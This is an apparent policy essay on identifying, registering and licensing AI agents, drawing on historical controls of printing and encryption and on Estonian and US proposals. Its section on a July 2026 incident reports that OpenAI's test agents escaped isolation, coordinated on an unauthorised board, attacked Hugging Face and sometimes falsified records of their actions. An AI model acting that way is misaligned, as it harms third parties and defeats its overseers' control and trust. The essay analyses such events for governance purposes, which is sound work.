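# Licensing Individual AI Agents: Lessons from Controls on Printing, Copying and Encryption

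## AI agents, running copies and four kinds of control

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using tools or online services. For example, an agent can buy a flight on an airline's site, while a chatbot can only suggest one. Companies use agents to write software, make purchases and work through business records. Several governments and researchers have proposed requiring whoever runs an agent to identify it, register it or obtain a licence for it.

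States have put general-purpose machines under this kind of control before. Between the sixteenth century and the end of the twentieth, they limited the number of printing presses, kept police files on typewriters and required permits to export encryption. Those controls left evidence of what officials managed to enforce, how people got round the rules and which lawful activities suffered. Applying that evidence to AI requires being clear about what the new rules would control, because "an AI agent" can mean a product, one customer's set-up of that product, or a single running copy.

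### Model, agent and instance

A trained model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the design that uses them to turn input text into output text. The file does nothing until a computer runs it, and ordinary use does not change it.

A developer builds an agent around a model. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a series of actions, with a language model determining their kind, order and number along the way. Besides the model, such a system usually has a record of what it has done so far, a set of tools (database queries, email, running code) and some rules from the developer. In each cycle, a surrounding program sends the model the task and the record, the model outputs the next action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the record. A financial agent might query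 a database, fetch market prices, run a calculation and email the answer. Systems can be agents to different degrees. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) places a system higher on the scale the more it acts in the world towards long-term goals without human direction, and puts image classifiers near the bottom.

An instance is one running copy. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties each instance to one user and one history of interaction. A single chat session is therefore roughly one instance, and asking the chatbot to redo an answer creates another. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently if their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them.

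Instances differ mostly in their histories, which the surrounding program stores outside the model. The same loaded weights can therefore process steps for many histories, in turn or together. An operator who needs more capacity copies the weights to more machines. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, observe that one configured agent may run as thousands of simultaneous copies. They warn against treating the model, the configured agent and the running process as one thing, because a description of the weights does not identify which process is making a request. Counting gets harder when someone copies an agent partway through its work, because it is then unclear which of the two is the original, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out.

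### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 the difference between a model and its instances became a practical problem. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that a system of autonomous agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company's staff had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model had powered the attack, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone can download, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

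The agents were OpenAI's. They got out while the company was testing its models' hacking ability in what it believed was isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a security alert on 19 July set off an internal investigation, staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed it on 21 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports from OpenAI's conference talk that the company found out it was responsible when it asked for the agents' credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. For several days, then, Hugging Face knew of the attack, but neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

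The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its tests. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR counts each run as an agent, so the 1,200 were instances of a handful of models. Some had identical assignments. One agent with the same task as the board's founder chose a variant of the founder's name when it joined, so that others could tell them apart.

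Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and, by their estimate, about $400,000 in computing credits working out which agents did what. They had some 1,300 transcripts, too much to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified records of actions, though every case the investigators saw was a small test. A regulator with less access would presumably have learned less.

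Officials quickly took up the question of attribution. In September two members of the US House of Representatives cited the incident when they introduced a bill on the security of AI agents, so that organisations could "know exactly who's behind them", in the words of the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had proposed a federal registry of trustworthy agents before the incident, on 29 June, mainly for the sake of consumers and competition (Office of Mark Warner, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*, 2026). Ordinary business use raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, the passwords that programs present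 to online services. When agents share a key, a log of its use does not show which agent used it.

The incident is good evidence that attribution matters, but weaker evidence that a register would supply it. OpenAI is already well known, and a government list of AI companies would have included it, but nothing linked the traffic at Hugging Face to the company. A code on every outgoing request might have provided that link. However, OpenAI had not given these agents internet access, and they got out by a route where the company would have had little reason to attach a code.

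### Four duties, from notice to licence

Proposals for AI agents often treat duties with quite different demands as if they were the same. The example of a workshop with one printing press is enough to show the differences. Suppose an official picks up a pamphlet in the street and wants to know where it came from.

**Notice** is a duty to disclose that a controlled kind of machine is in use. The printer adds a line to each sheet stating that a press produced it. The official learns that a press exists, but not which one or whose it is. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues note that a person who knows this may still not know which system it is.

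**Identification** is a duty to give each machine a unique code and to show that code on whatever the machine produces. If the press is number 41, every sheet it prints carries that number. The official can then tell that two pamphlets came from the same press, and can match them to the press if a search finds it. The official cannot learn from the number alone who has the press or where it is.

**Registration** is a duty to record the machine and its owner. The printer files a name, an address and the machine's number, 41, with a clerk, who must accept any complete entry. The printer may then start printing. The official looks up 41 in the record and visits the printer.

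A **licence** is a permission that the printer must obtain before printing and that the authority can refuse or later withdraw. If the authority dislikes a pamphlet, it can close the shop without proving that the pamphlet broke any other law. Some governments also set a quota, a fixed maximum number of licences, so even a blameless applicant was refused once all the licences had been issued.

The last step, licensing, is the largest because it lets someone other than the printer decide whether to print. The first three duties leave that decision with the printer. A register can still do harm, since the police can use its names and addresses to find printers if the government later turns against pamphlets. A duty also doesn't automatically include the ones before it. If a state registers every press but doesn't require a number on the sheets, an official who finds a sheet in the street has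 a list of suspects but no way to tell which of them printed it.

Statutes do not always use the words this way. Warner's bill, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it, would require companies that offer agents to register before their agents got access to large platforms, and the Federal Trade Commission could remove companies from the register for breaking the rules. Although the bill calls this registration, it is close to a licence in substance.

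### Who would bear the duty

The owner of a printing press is usually also the person who answers for its output, but with an AI agent these are often different parties. In the case of a software travel agent, one company, the developer, trained the model. A second company, the provider, built a booking service on it and runs it for customers. A traveller, the principal, told the agent to find a hotel, and one instance, which existed for perhaps ten minutes, made the booking. Chan and colleagues draw similar distinctions in *Visibility into AI Agents* and add the compute provider, the firm that owns the hardware. One party can also hold several roles. Somebody who downloads a model and runs it at home is both provider and principal, and in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI held nearly every role.

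An instance cannot bear a legal duty under present law because it is not a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports two solutions that Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh have described. The law could tie each agent to a responsible human, or make the agent a legal person with its own assets to pay court judgments. Unless agents become legal persons, "licensing an instance" means that a person or company must obtain a licence for it, much as a car's owner obtains its number plate.

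Licensing individual agents differs from licensing a company or a model. Few companies train leading models, so an official can read each application, visit the premises and ask questions. But withdrawing a large provider's licence stops every harmless instance along with the bad one, so a regulator will hesitate to do it. Licensing a model means examining one set of weights, and the result covers all copies. Chan and colleagues caution, however, that tests before release cannot account for the tools and instructions that users add later, which determine much of an instance's behaviour.

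In theory, licensing each instance would meet both objections. A regulator could revoke one hijacked copy's licence and leave the rest alone. But even with 20,000 agents, a low reading of METR's "tens of thousands", an official who spent one minute on each application would need 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. The episode that METR studied was over in six days. Software would therefore have to issue the licences, without an official weighing each case. A licence that software grants within milliseconds to anyone who meets fixed conditions is much like registration with a power of revocation, though that power may well be worth having.

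### The earlier regimes, and where the comparison strains

Earlier governments imposed these duties on other machines in various combinations. The main cases are:

- England, 1586 to 1695, with gaps: limits on the number of presses, and licences to print
- Britain, from 1799: registration of individual presses
- Romania, from 1983: police registration of typewriters
- Colour copiers and printers, from the 1980s: tiny marks on each page that identify the machine
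- Compact disc plants, from the 1990s: codes that identify the plant, and in some places licences to operate
- United States, 1992: a required limit on serial copying in digital audio recorders
- United States, 1993: the Clipper chip, an encryption device to which the government would hold spare keys
- United States, from the Cold War to a major relaxation in 2000: licences to export encryption

Most of these machines copy or conceal information, and agents differ from them in three respects that affect how far the lessons carry over.

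A press prints text that a person has set in type, and any harm comes through its readers. An AI agent can cause harm directly by spending money, deleting files or breaking into a network, and it can do so without being asked. OpenAI described the July attack as involving "dangerous actions that no human directed". These differences strengthen the case for control and weaken the objection that any licence is censorship, although agents also write and publish. They also make a register less informative. The owner of a registered press almost certainly knew what it printed, but an agent's owner may not have expected what the agent did. Inspecting the agent beforehand might not have revealed it either, because different runs on the same task can take different paths.

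AI agents also cost little to start. A press was heavy, needed type, paper and trained workers, and stayed in one place for years, so an official could count presses by walking round the town. An agent can start other agents in moments, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had done this. Hugging Face's attackers used what the company called "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", meaning temporary isolated computers. A register of such short-lived agents would mostly list ones that had already stopped running. A quota on agents would be hard to define, let alone enforce, unless it limited computing power instead.

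The third difference works partly in the regulator's favour. Every agent runs on a computer, often one owned by a large company. The provider can see what goes into an agent and what comes out, and a cloud company can notice a large deployment by the computing power it uses. Nobody was in a similar position to monitor a printing press hidden in a cellar. Chan and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers probably accounted for a substantial share of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through them. But people can also run downloadable models on their own hardware, and they may have good reasons to. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the safety filters blocked its requests, which were full of real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on the company's own machines, and finished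 in hours work that would usually take days. A rule requiring a licence for every agent would have covered those agents too, even though they were being used in an emergency.

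## What counts as one agent and how it could carry an identifier

Anyone who sets up a register has to decide what gets an entry. This is easy for cars, because a car remains one car from the factory to the scrapyard, but an entry for an AI agent could refer to several different things. The choice affects both the size of the register and what an official can learn from it.

Suppose a million people each give an agent ten tasks a day, and for each task the agent starts fifty subagents, helpers that each do part of the work. The subagents alone would add 1,000,000 × 10 × 50 = 500 million entries a day to a register of instances, or nearly 5,800 every second. A register of principals, the people who gave the tasks, would hold one million entries and change only when somebody joined or left.

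Storing 500 million new codes a day would be feasible. At one kilobyte per entry, they would take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. *How to Count AIs* notes that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates to websites, answers more than 4 billion status requests a day. But an entry only helps if it leads to someone who can explain what the agent did or stop it, which a code doesn't do on its own.

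### An ID for each instance

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues propose identifying individual instances, each defined by a user and a history. The user can be a person, a group or another program. The history is the context window, the text a model takes into account when producing its next output.

They draw the line there because earlier events in a session influence what the agent does next, while events in another customer's session with the same model normally do not. A hotel may therefore have reason to distrust one hijacked session but not the thousands of others.

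The ID works like the tail number of an aircraft, which lets a mechanic look up the repairs on a particular Boeing 747. It consists of an identifier and attributes. The identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance, so a session with an AI travel agent might be "travel-4:7731". For the attributes, the paper tentatively suggests a system card (the developer's account of what the system can do and how it performed in tests), a record of past incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that started this one or that it started.

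When a user opens a new session, the provider's software generates an ID and attaches it to each request that the agent sends to a hotel or a bank. The hotel or bank, the user and any agents on the other side can read the ID immediately, while auditors and regulators can get it later from records. They need not all see the same information, and the user's name, for instance, could go only to government authorities.

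Anybody can type a code, so IDs need protection against forgery. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the hotel, invent one and attribute it to a well-known provider, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption protects IDs in transit. To guard against invented IDs, the provider uses a secret key to create a digital signature that nobody else can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key. To stop attackers from reusing genuine IDs, the provider has to bind the ID to each output, much as existing standards bind a record of origin to a photograph.

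How much IDs would help depends on the case. Suppose an agent malfunctions and starts spamming online forums. Each forum can already block it, but the agent can move on to the next one. With an ID, several forums can report the same ID, and the provider can find that instance and stop it. In another of the paper's examples, a user directs a group of agents to make scam phone calls. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might manage without IDs by tracing internet addresses, so IDs might only save time.

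### Subagents, copies and very short lives

If an agent starts fifty subagents, each counts as a new instance because it has its own context window. Each gets an ID with a link to the agent that started it. If subagent 17 makes a fraudulent booking, an investigator can follow the link to the main agent and from there to the user's account. This works only if someone records the links. A provider can record them when it runs the software that starts the subagents, but it may not notice when a user's own program calls two agents separately and combines their answers. The subagents may also run with several providers.

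Chan and colleagues tentatively advise that an agent should keep its ID when it is paused and later resumed, since its earlier instructions and incidents still affect it. A user can get around this by pasting the old conversation into a new session, which gets a clean ID. The provider could catch some of these cases by comparing a user's sessions for similar text. That would mean closer surveillance of what people write, and Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

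Copying an agent midway produces two instances with separate IDs, both linked to their common ancestor. Which one is the original hardly matters for tracing harm, since both lead back to the same history and user.

If the provider replaces the model, the first half of the identifier should change, so that "travel-4:7731" becomes "travel-5:7731". The second half can presumably stay, because the user and the history are the same. A hotel's staff can then tell from the identifier that old safety tests may no longer apply and that earlier incidents in the session may still matter, without having to decide whether this is still the same agent.

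An agent that runs for only 20 milliseconds also counts as an instance under the definition, but a register might be too slow to handle it. *How to Count AIs* estimates from typical network delays that checking a credential against a public registry would take 100 to 300 milliseconds, five to fifteen times as long as the agent runs. Such an agent would have to use a credential that its parent had obtained earlier, and the provider could log the agent afterwards.

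The definition holds up fairly well, largely because IDs can be linked to one another. The scheme is weaker where it depends on people to issue and use IDs honestly. Providers may attach outdated information. Chan and colleagues point out that by April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. Users may lend an ID to somebody else's agent. If IDs can be forged, an innocent user may be blamed for an attacker's agent, which is why Chan and colleagues advise against relying on IDs as the only evidence.

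A bigger gap is that people who run a downloaded model at home have no provider to issue an ID. The paper suggests that their software could request one automatically, the way websites get certificates from Let's Encrypt. But Let's Encrypt checks that the applicant controls a particular web address, and an agent on a home computer has no obvious equivalent to check.

### Tying the agent to a device

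*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a piece of hardware for that purpose. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. Drake also runs a beta registration service based on the design.

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a chip with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. In the draft's top tier, an agent is enrolled when its machine proves to an accredited registrar that it has a genuine chip. A central registry then checks that the chip has never supported another identity and issues a permanent code of twenty consonants. The draft leaves out vowels and digits so that people don't register codes in bulk to keep the ones that spell words or look special. A second tier accepts a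 physical security token in place of the chip.

In these two tiers, each device can only ever support one identity, so a spammer who wants a thousand such identities must obtain a thousand devices. Three lower tiers accept other kinds of keys, down to ordinary software keys, with no guarantee that identities are scarce.

Drake's unit is the "independently accountable actor", and the draft explicitly excludes "every execution instance". The fifty subagents therefore don't need their own codes, and pausing an agent or replacing its model doesn't change the register. This choice makes sense at scale, because giving every subagent a top-tier identity would use up 500 million devices a day, none of which could ever support another identity.

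A chip shows which device signed a message, but malware on the same machine can use the chip too. Drake accepts this objection and leaves the agent's behaviour to other safeguards. A second objection is that many agents run in data centres on virtual machines, whose simulated chips don't qualify for the top tiers. A company could buy a separate security token for each identity, which is practical for a hundred long-running agents but not for a hundred thousand short-lived ones.

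A more basic problem for a regulator is that the registry's record does not name the person behind the agent. Registrars may collect contact details but don't have to. No one can revoke the identity either, because the draft deliberately gives no organisation that power. The design lets a hotel recognise a returning agent and refuse it if it caused trouble. To support licensing, it would also need a responsible person and a means of revocation, both of which Drake chose to leave out.

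### Credentials, companies and people

When an AI agent makes a fraudulent booking, the hotel wants to know who sent it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) starts from that question. In its design, a traveller issues the agent a delegation credential, which is a signed digital document. The hotel can use it to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that this user has permitted the action.

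The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that already let people give an app access to their calendar or sign in to one site with an account from another. Its main advance over a bare ID is that it adds permissions. With a credential, a booking service stores the traveller's card and refuses anything above, say, €300, whatever the agent attempts. If the traveller instead pasted the card number and a budget into the agent's instructions, the limit would depend on the agent's reliability. A person could also issue separate credentials for work and private life, so that services could refuse a request that mixes the two.

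An attacker who hijacks the agent can still misuse its permissions. South and colleagues can answer that the limits cap the loss and that the signature shows whose authority the agent used. Credentials also suit large numbers of subagents, since each service can check a signature immediately without a central register, but without a register an official would have no list to consult.

Someone also has to be liable when an agent passes its permissions on to fifty others. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people own and AI agents run. A public registry lists its owners and its public key. The agent in charge holds the matching secret key and can give subagents limited tokens, such as one that only allows inspecting network settings or one that allows spending up to $100. Anything a subagent does under a token is legally the act of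 the A-corp, so a court doesn't have to count the subagents.

The paper argues that A-corps should do more than help the law reach an agent's owner. Owners can't foresee or watch everything their agents do, so the law must also deter the agents themselves by taking away the money and computing power they need to reach their goals. This requires penalizing the agent responsible. In the paper's example of twins, Anna is blamed for whatever Betty does, and punishing Anna won't deter Betty unless Betty cares about her.

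A-corps are supposed to solve this gradually. An agent that controls an A-corp's money has a reason to share control only with agents that pursue the same goals, and A-corps that share control carelessly will run out of money and disappear. Nobody can test this prediction yet because the legal form doesn't exist. The prediction also assumes that agents respond to financial loss much as firms do.

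A more immediate worry is that owners would set up a new A-corp for each risky task and leave it with little money to lose. The paper argues that the cost of registering and funding each one would discourage this, and that courts can already hold owners personally liable for a badly underfunded company. Whether this is enough depends on how the cost compares with the damages an owner could avoid, since a $50 fee will not deter someone who stands to avoid $50,000 in damages.

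The simplest option is to register only the principal. Like licensing a whole company, this is coarse, since a service that sees only a company's code must block all of its agents or none. But the provider can keep more detailed records itself. In the July attack, Hugging Face would have known whom to call from a single code meaning "OpenAI", and OpenAI already held the transcripts that showed which agent did what. A public register of principals, combined with providers' private logs of instances, would make it possible to identify both the principal and the agent, as long as providers kept those logs honestly.

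The table applies each unit to the example of a million people.

| Unit | Entries in the example | What a service could block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance (Chan and colleagues) | 510 million a day, including the main agents | One subagent | No obvious issuer for agents that people run at home |
| Device (Drake) | 1 million, with one device each | One enrolled identity | The record need not lead to a person |
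| Delegated credential (South and colleagues) | None in a central register | One agent's credential | A hijacked agent can misuse its permissions |
| Legal entity (*How to Count AIs*) | 1 million, with one A-corp each | One A-corp or one of its tokens | Owners could create many underfunded entities |
| Principal | 1 million | One person or company | One bad agent looks like all the others |

### A different code for each service

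Registering principals creates a privacy problem. If every agent displayed its principal's name, or even one fixed number, hotels, shops and forums could combine their records into a history of that person's activities. Drake acknowledges that the permanent code in the draft is intentionally easy to match across records and can indirectly expose information about the human behind an agent.

A pairwise pseudonymous identifier avoids much of this by giving each service a different code for the same person. "Pairwise" means that each code belongs to one pair, a person and a service. OpenID Connect already offers such codes as an option. Take a traveller called Maria whose agent needs to contact a hotel and an airline:

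1. Maria proves who she is to an issuer, which might be her agent's provider, a bank or a government office. The issuer opens account 5512 and stores her name with it.
2. Her agent asks the issuer for a credential to use at the hotel. The issuer takes the hotel's web address, the number 5512 and a secret that only the issuer has, and puts them through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The result is a code, say H7K2.
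3. The issuer signs a short statement that H7K2 is an agent of a person whose identity it has checked. The statement names the hotel and expires after an hour, so it is no use elsewhere or later.
4. The agent presents the statement and proves that it holds the key that goes with it. The hotel checks the issuer's signature. It now has evidence that a responsible person exists, but not who it is.
5. When the agent contacts the airline, the issuer repeats the calculation with the airline's address and gets a different code, Q9W4. The two companies can't tell from the codes that they have the same customer. If the agent returns to the hotel next month, the same inputs produce H7K2 again, and the hotel recognises it.
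6. If the agent commits fraud, the hotel gives H7K2 and its evidence to the police. With a court order, they require the issuer to look up the code, which leads to account 5512 and to Maria.

The second step needs the secret because, without it, anyone who knew the method could try a million account numbers in about a second and see which one produced H7K2.

*How to Count AIs* compares a similar arrangement to a payment card. A shop verifies that the card is valid, while the bank keeps the link to the cardholder and discloses it only under legal process. Maria's agent can identify a subagent by adding a number to the code. The hotel then sees H7K2-17 and can block only that subagent, and the provider can check its log to see what subagent 17 was doing.

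The protection does little for Maria when her agent books a hotel, because a booking usually includes the guest's name. It helps her more when the agent reads a medical site or posts in a political forum. Chan and colleagues also warn that the times and details of an agent's activities may be enough to identify its user.

Bans also become harder to enforce. If the hotel blocks H7K2, the airline cannot apply the ban to Q9W4. The hotel can report the code to the issuer, which can stop issuing any credentials for account 5512. But this gives the issuer the power to shut a person's agents out of every service that requires credentials.

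The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the issuer, which holds the names and, in this simple version, also sees each service that Maria's agent visits. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that thieves could steal a provider's internal database linking IDs to user accounts, and that overreaching governments could force the provider to reveal who uses a particular system. One organisation could hold the names while another issues the codes, so that neither could identify Maria alone. However, a court, or a government without independent courts, could still order both to cooperate.

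### Checking the agent's legal authority

Even a perfect identifier does not show whether the agent had the right to do what it did. *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, argues that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted it authority. For example, an employee's agent might hold a working key to the company's bank account that the employee had no right to give it.

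The paper's remedy is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). An owner enters the agent in a registry as a "legal object" tied to one or more identified people or companies. The entry has "smart legal instruments" attached, which are legal documents, such as contracts, in a form that software can evaluate. When the agent tries to act, software checks the action against these documents. A "legal context clause" can bring in the legislation, regulations and court decisions in force at the time. AULA also includes a way to end the agent's authority, which the paper calls a legal kill switch.

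In Maria's case, the hotel can learn from a pairwise code that someone is responsible for the agent, and from a delegation credential that the agent may spend €300. AULA would also check whether the purchase complies with the contract behind that permission and with the law in force at the time, and it would record who is responsible for the result. The paper argues that owners need this too, because if the law made them liable for all harm their agents cause, regardless of fault, they would hesitate to use agents without a way to manage and insure against the risk.

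Much law doesn't translate into checks of this kind. Software can test whether a payment exceeds €300 much more easily than whether someone took "reasonable care", which judges disagree about even after hearing evidence for days. The most defensible version of AULA would automate clear limits and send doubtful cases to a person, but agents that act thousands of times an hour could produce more doubtful cases than people can review.

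AULA also doesn't settle what counts as one agent. The paper's definition of an AI agent includes an agent created by another agent and a system made up of several agents, so a main agent with fifty subagents could count as fifty-two agents: the main agent, the fifty subagents and the group as a whole. The owner would have to choose which of these to register, and two owners with identical systems might choose differently.

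The paper lists participants outside the framework as one of its limits and empirical validation as one of its open questions. To deal with those participants, it says organisations should admit only registered agents, and it discusses making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. If someone can also suspend an entry, this registration, like that in Warner's bill, comes close to a licence.

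### Asking more of some agents than of others

Most of what agents do is too minor to justify all these requirements, and several of the proposals vary them. Chan and colleagues would concentrate IDs on settings such as large financial transactions and contact with people by phone or message. Even there, they would let agents without IDs use a service, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests. *How to Count AIs* goes further and would eventually require an A-corp for any agent that takes economically significant actions. It also describes a lighter version that covers only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Drake's tiers grade the evidence behind an identity rather than the risk of the task. A service can combine the two approaches by asking for stronger evidence for riskier tasks.

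A sensible arrangement might require no identifier for an agent that reads public web pages, a pairwise code for one that buys a train ticket, and a code backed by a physical token for one that moves €50,000. This would keep most everyday activity out of any register, and people who run small agents at home could experiment without a provider's permission.

Agents are unusually good at staying under thresholds, however. If the strict rules begin at €1,000, an agent can have fifty subagents send €900 each and move €45,000 without triggering them. Human customers use the same tactic, but they have to recruit helpers, while an agent can start subagents in moments. Every payment looks small if each subagent counts as a separate customer, but if all fifty carry the same pairwise code, a bank can add up the payments and apply the strict rules. Spreading the payments over fifty banks would defeat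 that check, because each bank would see a different code and only the issuer could connect them.

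## Agent registration in Estonian, American and Chinese policy

Governments that want to register AI agents have so far avoided counting running copies. A bill that Estonia's cabinet approved in November 2026 would let a person register one extra code for software that acts in their name. In the United States, a Senate bill would require the companies behind certain agents to register with a federal agency. China has proposed exploring a registration platform.

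### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026 Estonia's government announced that it intended to be the first in the world to create official digital identities for AI agents. The idea came from Eesti.ai, an advisory board that Prime Minister Kristen Michal had set up. According to the Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), the identities would let agents act for people, companies and organisations within defined limits. An owner could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a certain sum. Without such limits, people who want an agent's help may have to give it access to all their rights, services and data.

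Michal called the new identity "an AI personal identification code" in a post that appears in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). Some of the press took this to mean that agents would become something like citizens. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) mentions a Bloomberg headline about legal rights for bots and a former minister's remark about the world's "first official non-human member of society". Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, thinks nearly all of this coverage missed the point. He describes the plan as modest because it extends a system that Estonians already use to delegate authority to each other.

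Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, the *isikukood*. Banks, pharmacies, schools and state registries file a person's records under it. The code isn't secret and appears on invoices and class lists. Someone who learns it can't do much, because acting as its owner also requires the right PIN and either an ID card or one of its two phone-based equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID.

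Estonians also use these codes to act for one another. Suppose Kadri owns a small firm and hires an accountant. On the tax board's website, Kadri uses the accountant's code to give her permission to file the firm's returns. (Ilves counts at least 191 separate permissions that he can grant for tax and customs reporting alone.) The accountant then logs in with her own ID card, so the website can distinguish her from Kadri and check what Kadri has allowed her to do and when the permission ends. If Kadri instead gives the work to an AI agent and lets it use her login, the website cannot distinguish the agent from Kadri.

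Under the plan Ilves described in August, Kadri could request a second code for her software. It would look like a personal code but probably begin with a 9, and a separate register would link it to her. She could authorise that code to prepare the firm's returns but not to submit them. The code wouldn't belong to any particular agent, so Kadri could replace all of hers without requesting a new one. Ilves cites the Estonian technologist Taavi Kotka, who observed that a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day.

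### From announcement to cabinet approval

The plan had become a draft law by October. Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, had previously run e-Residency, a programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. Other public bodies got 12 days to respond. By 19 October, practitioners, state agencies and lawyers had criticised the draft and other ministries had said nothing, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости.

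The ministry also narrowed the plan, which originally let both individuals and companies register agents and let one person have several. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes a version in which only individuals can register, with one agent each, and the government will assess how this works before taking further steps. Kadri's firm could therefore not get a code of its own at first, although the June announcement had promised identities for companies' agents too.

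"One agent each" is probably less strict than it sounds. If the code still works as Ilves described it, each person gets one code and can use it for any number of programs. An official who looks up the code will find its holder, which is enough to establish who is responsible. But the code doesn't show which program acted, or which running copy of it, so a service can only block all of the holder's agents or none, as with any register of principals.

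Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state, criticised the draft most harshly. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that did approve it.

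Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, objected that registration alone doesn't make an agent secure. An agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign documents as securely as a person can with an ID card. Otherwise, Ansper warned, users might give broad authority to something weaker than their own card, and overall security would fall. Suppose Kadri lets her agent make payments from the firm's account. Her own signing key is in the chip of her ID card and needs a PIN, but the agent's key might be in an ordinary file on her laptop. A thief who copied that file could empty the account without the card.

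Vahtras replied to the critics that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own. This is a good answer to the fear that Estonia is creating artificial citizens, but it does not address Ansper's objection, since the thief in the example needs only Kadri's authority and does not need the agent to be a legal person.

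Ilves addressed this point two months before Cybernetica's comments became news. He wrote that security in Estonia comes from cards, keys and permissions, with which the country has long experience, and has never depended on the code itself. The agent code would rely on the same tools. That makes Ansper's requirement look achievable, but it doesn't show that the draft met it. The existing cards and apps also assume that a person is there to enter a PIN. An agent that files documents at three in the morning must either wait for its owner or hold a key that it can use alone, and Ansper is worried about the second option.

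*Reason Reserve / Aruait*, from the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), describes a separate state project that is working on part of the problem. The €1 million project runs from May 2026 to April 2028. It deals with how a public service can check whom an agent represents and what it may do, while the code initiative deals with how people grant that authority. RIA treats reading information, performing an action and signing as separate matters. Permission for an agent to retrieve Kadri's tax records should not automatically let it change them, and permission to prepare a return does not settle whether Kadri must sign it herself. RIA will choose the detailed design after analysis and tests. Estonia could therefore issue codes well before its public services share a reliable way to check what a code's holder may do.

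Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would amend the Public Information Act and let people register an agent code, according to *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). The parliament, the Riigikogu, must approve the bill before it can become law. The bill's stated purpose is to show clearly whether a person or an agent performed an action, and to make agents' actions safe, controllable and traceable to a particular person. Supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a PR trick, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026).

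The critics have a point about the first of these purposes, because registration is optional under the bill. An agent code shows that software sent a request, but a request without a code may come from Kadri or from an agent using Kadri's login. The code can therefore identify the agents of people who want to be open about using them, but it can't show that anyone is human.

To explain why agents need state regulation, Vahtras pointed out that people give them their credit card details to buy flights. The code would also do little about this danger, because a foreign airline that accepts card numbers has no reason to consult an Estonian register, and the agent will still have the card number. The code is more promising for services inside Estonia's system, where a tax office or a bank can refuse anything the owner has not permitted. Ilves notes that this system already carries several billion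 queries a year, most of them between machines.

### The AI AGENT Act in the United States

Large platforms can keep customers by making it hard for outside software to work with their accounts. Senator Warner's bill, introduced as S. 5051 on 21 July, would let people appoint an agent that the platform must admit. The June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a right to appoint a "custodial user agent", a software agent that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable.

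A platform counts as large if it has more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, roughly one resident in seven. Passing that threshold in a single month is enough, so a retailer that does so only in December would qualify for the following year. The draft covers consumer services in communications, retail and information, including social media, personal finance and AI, so a popular chatbot could have to admit other companies' agents.

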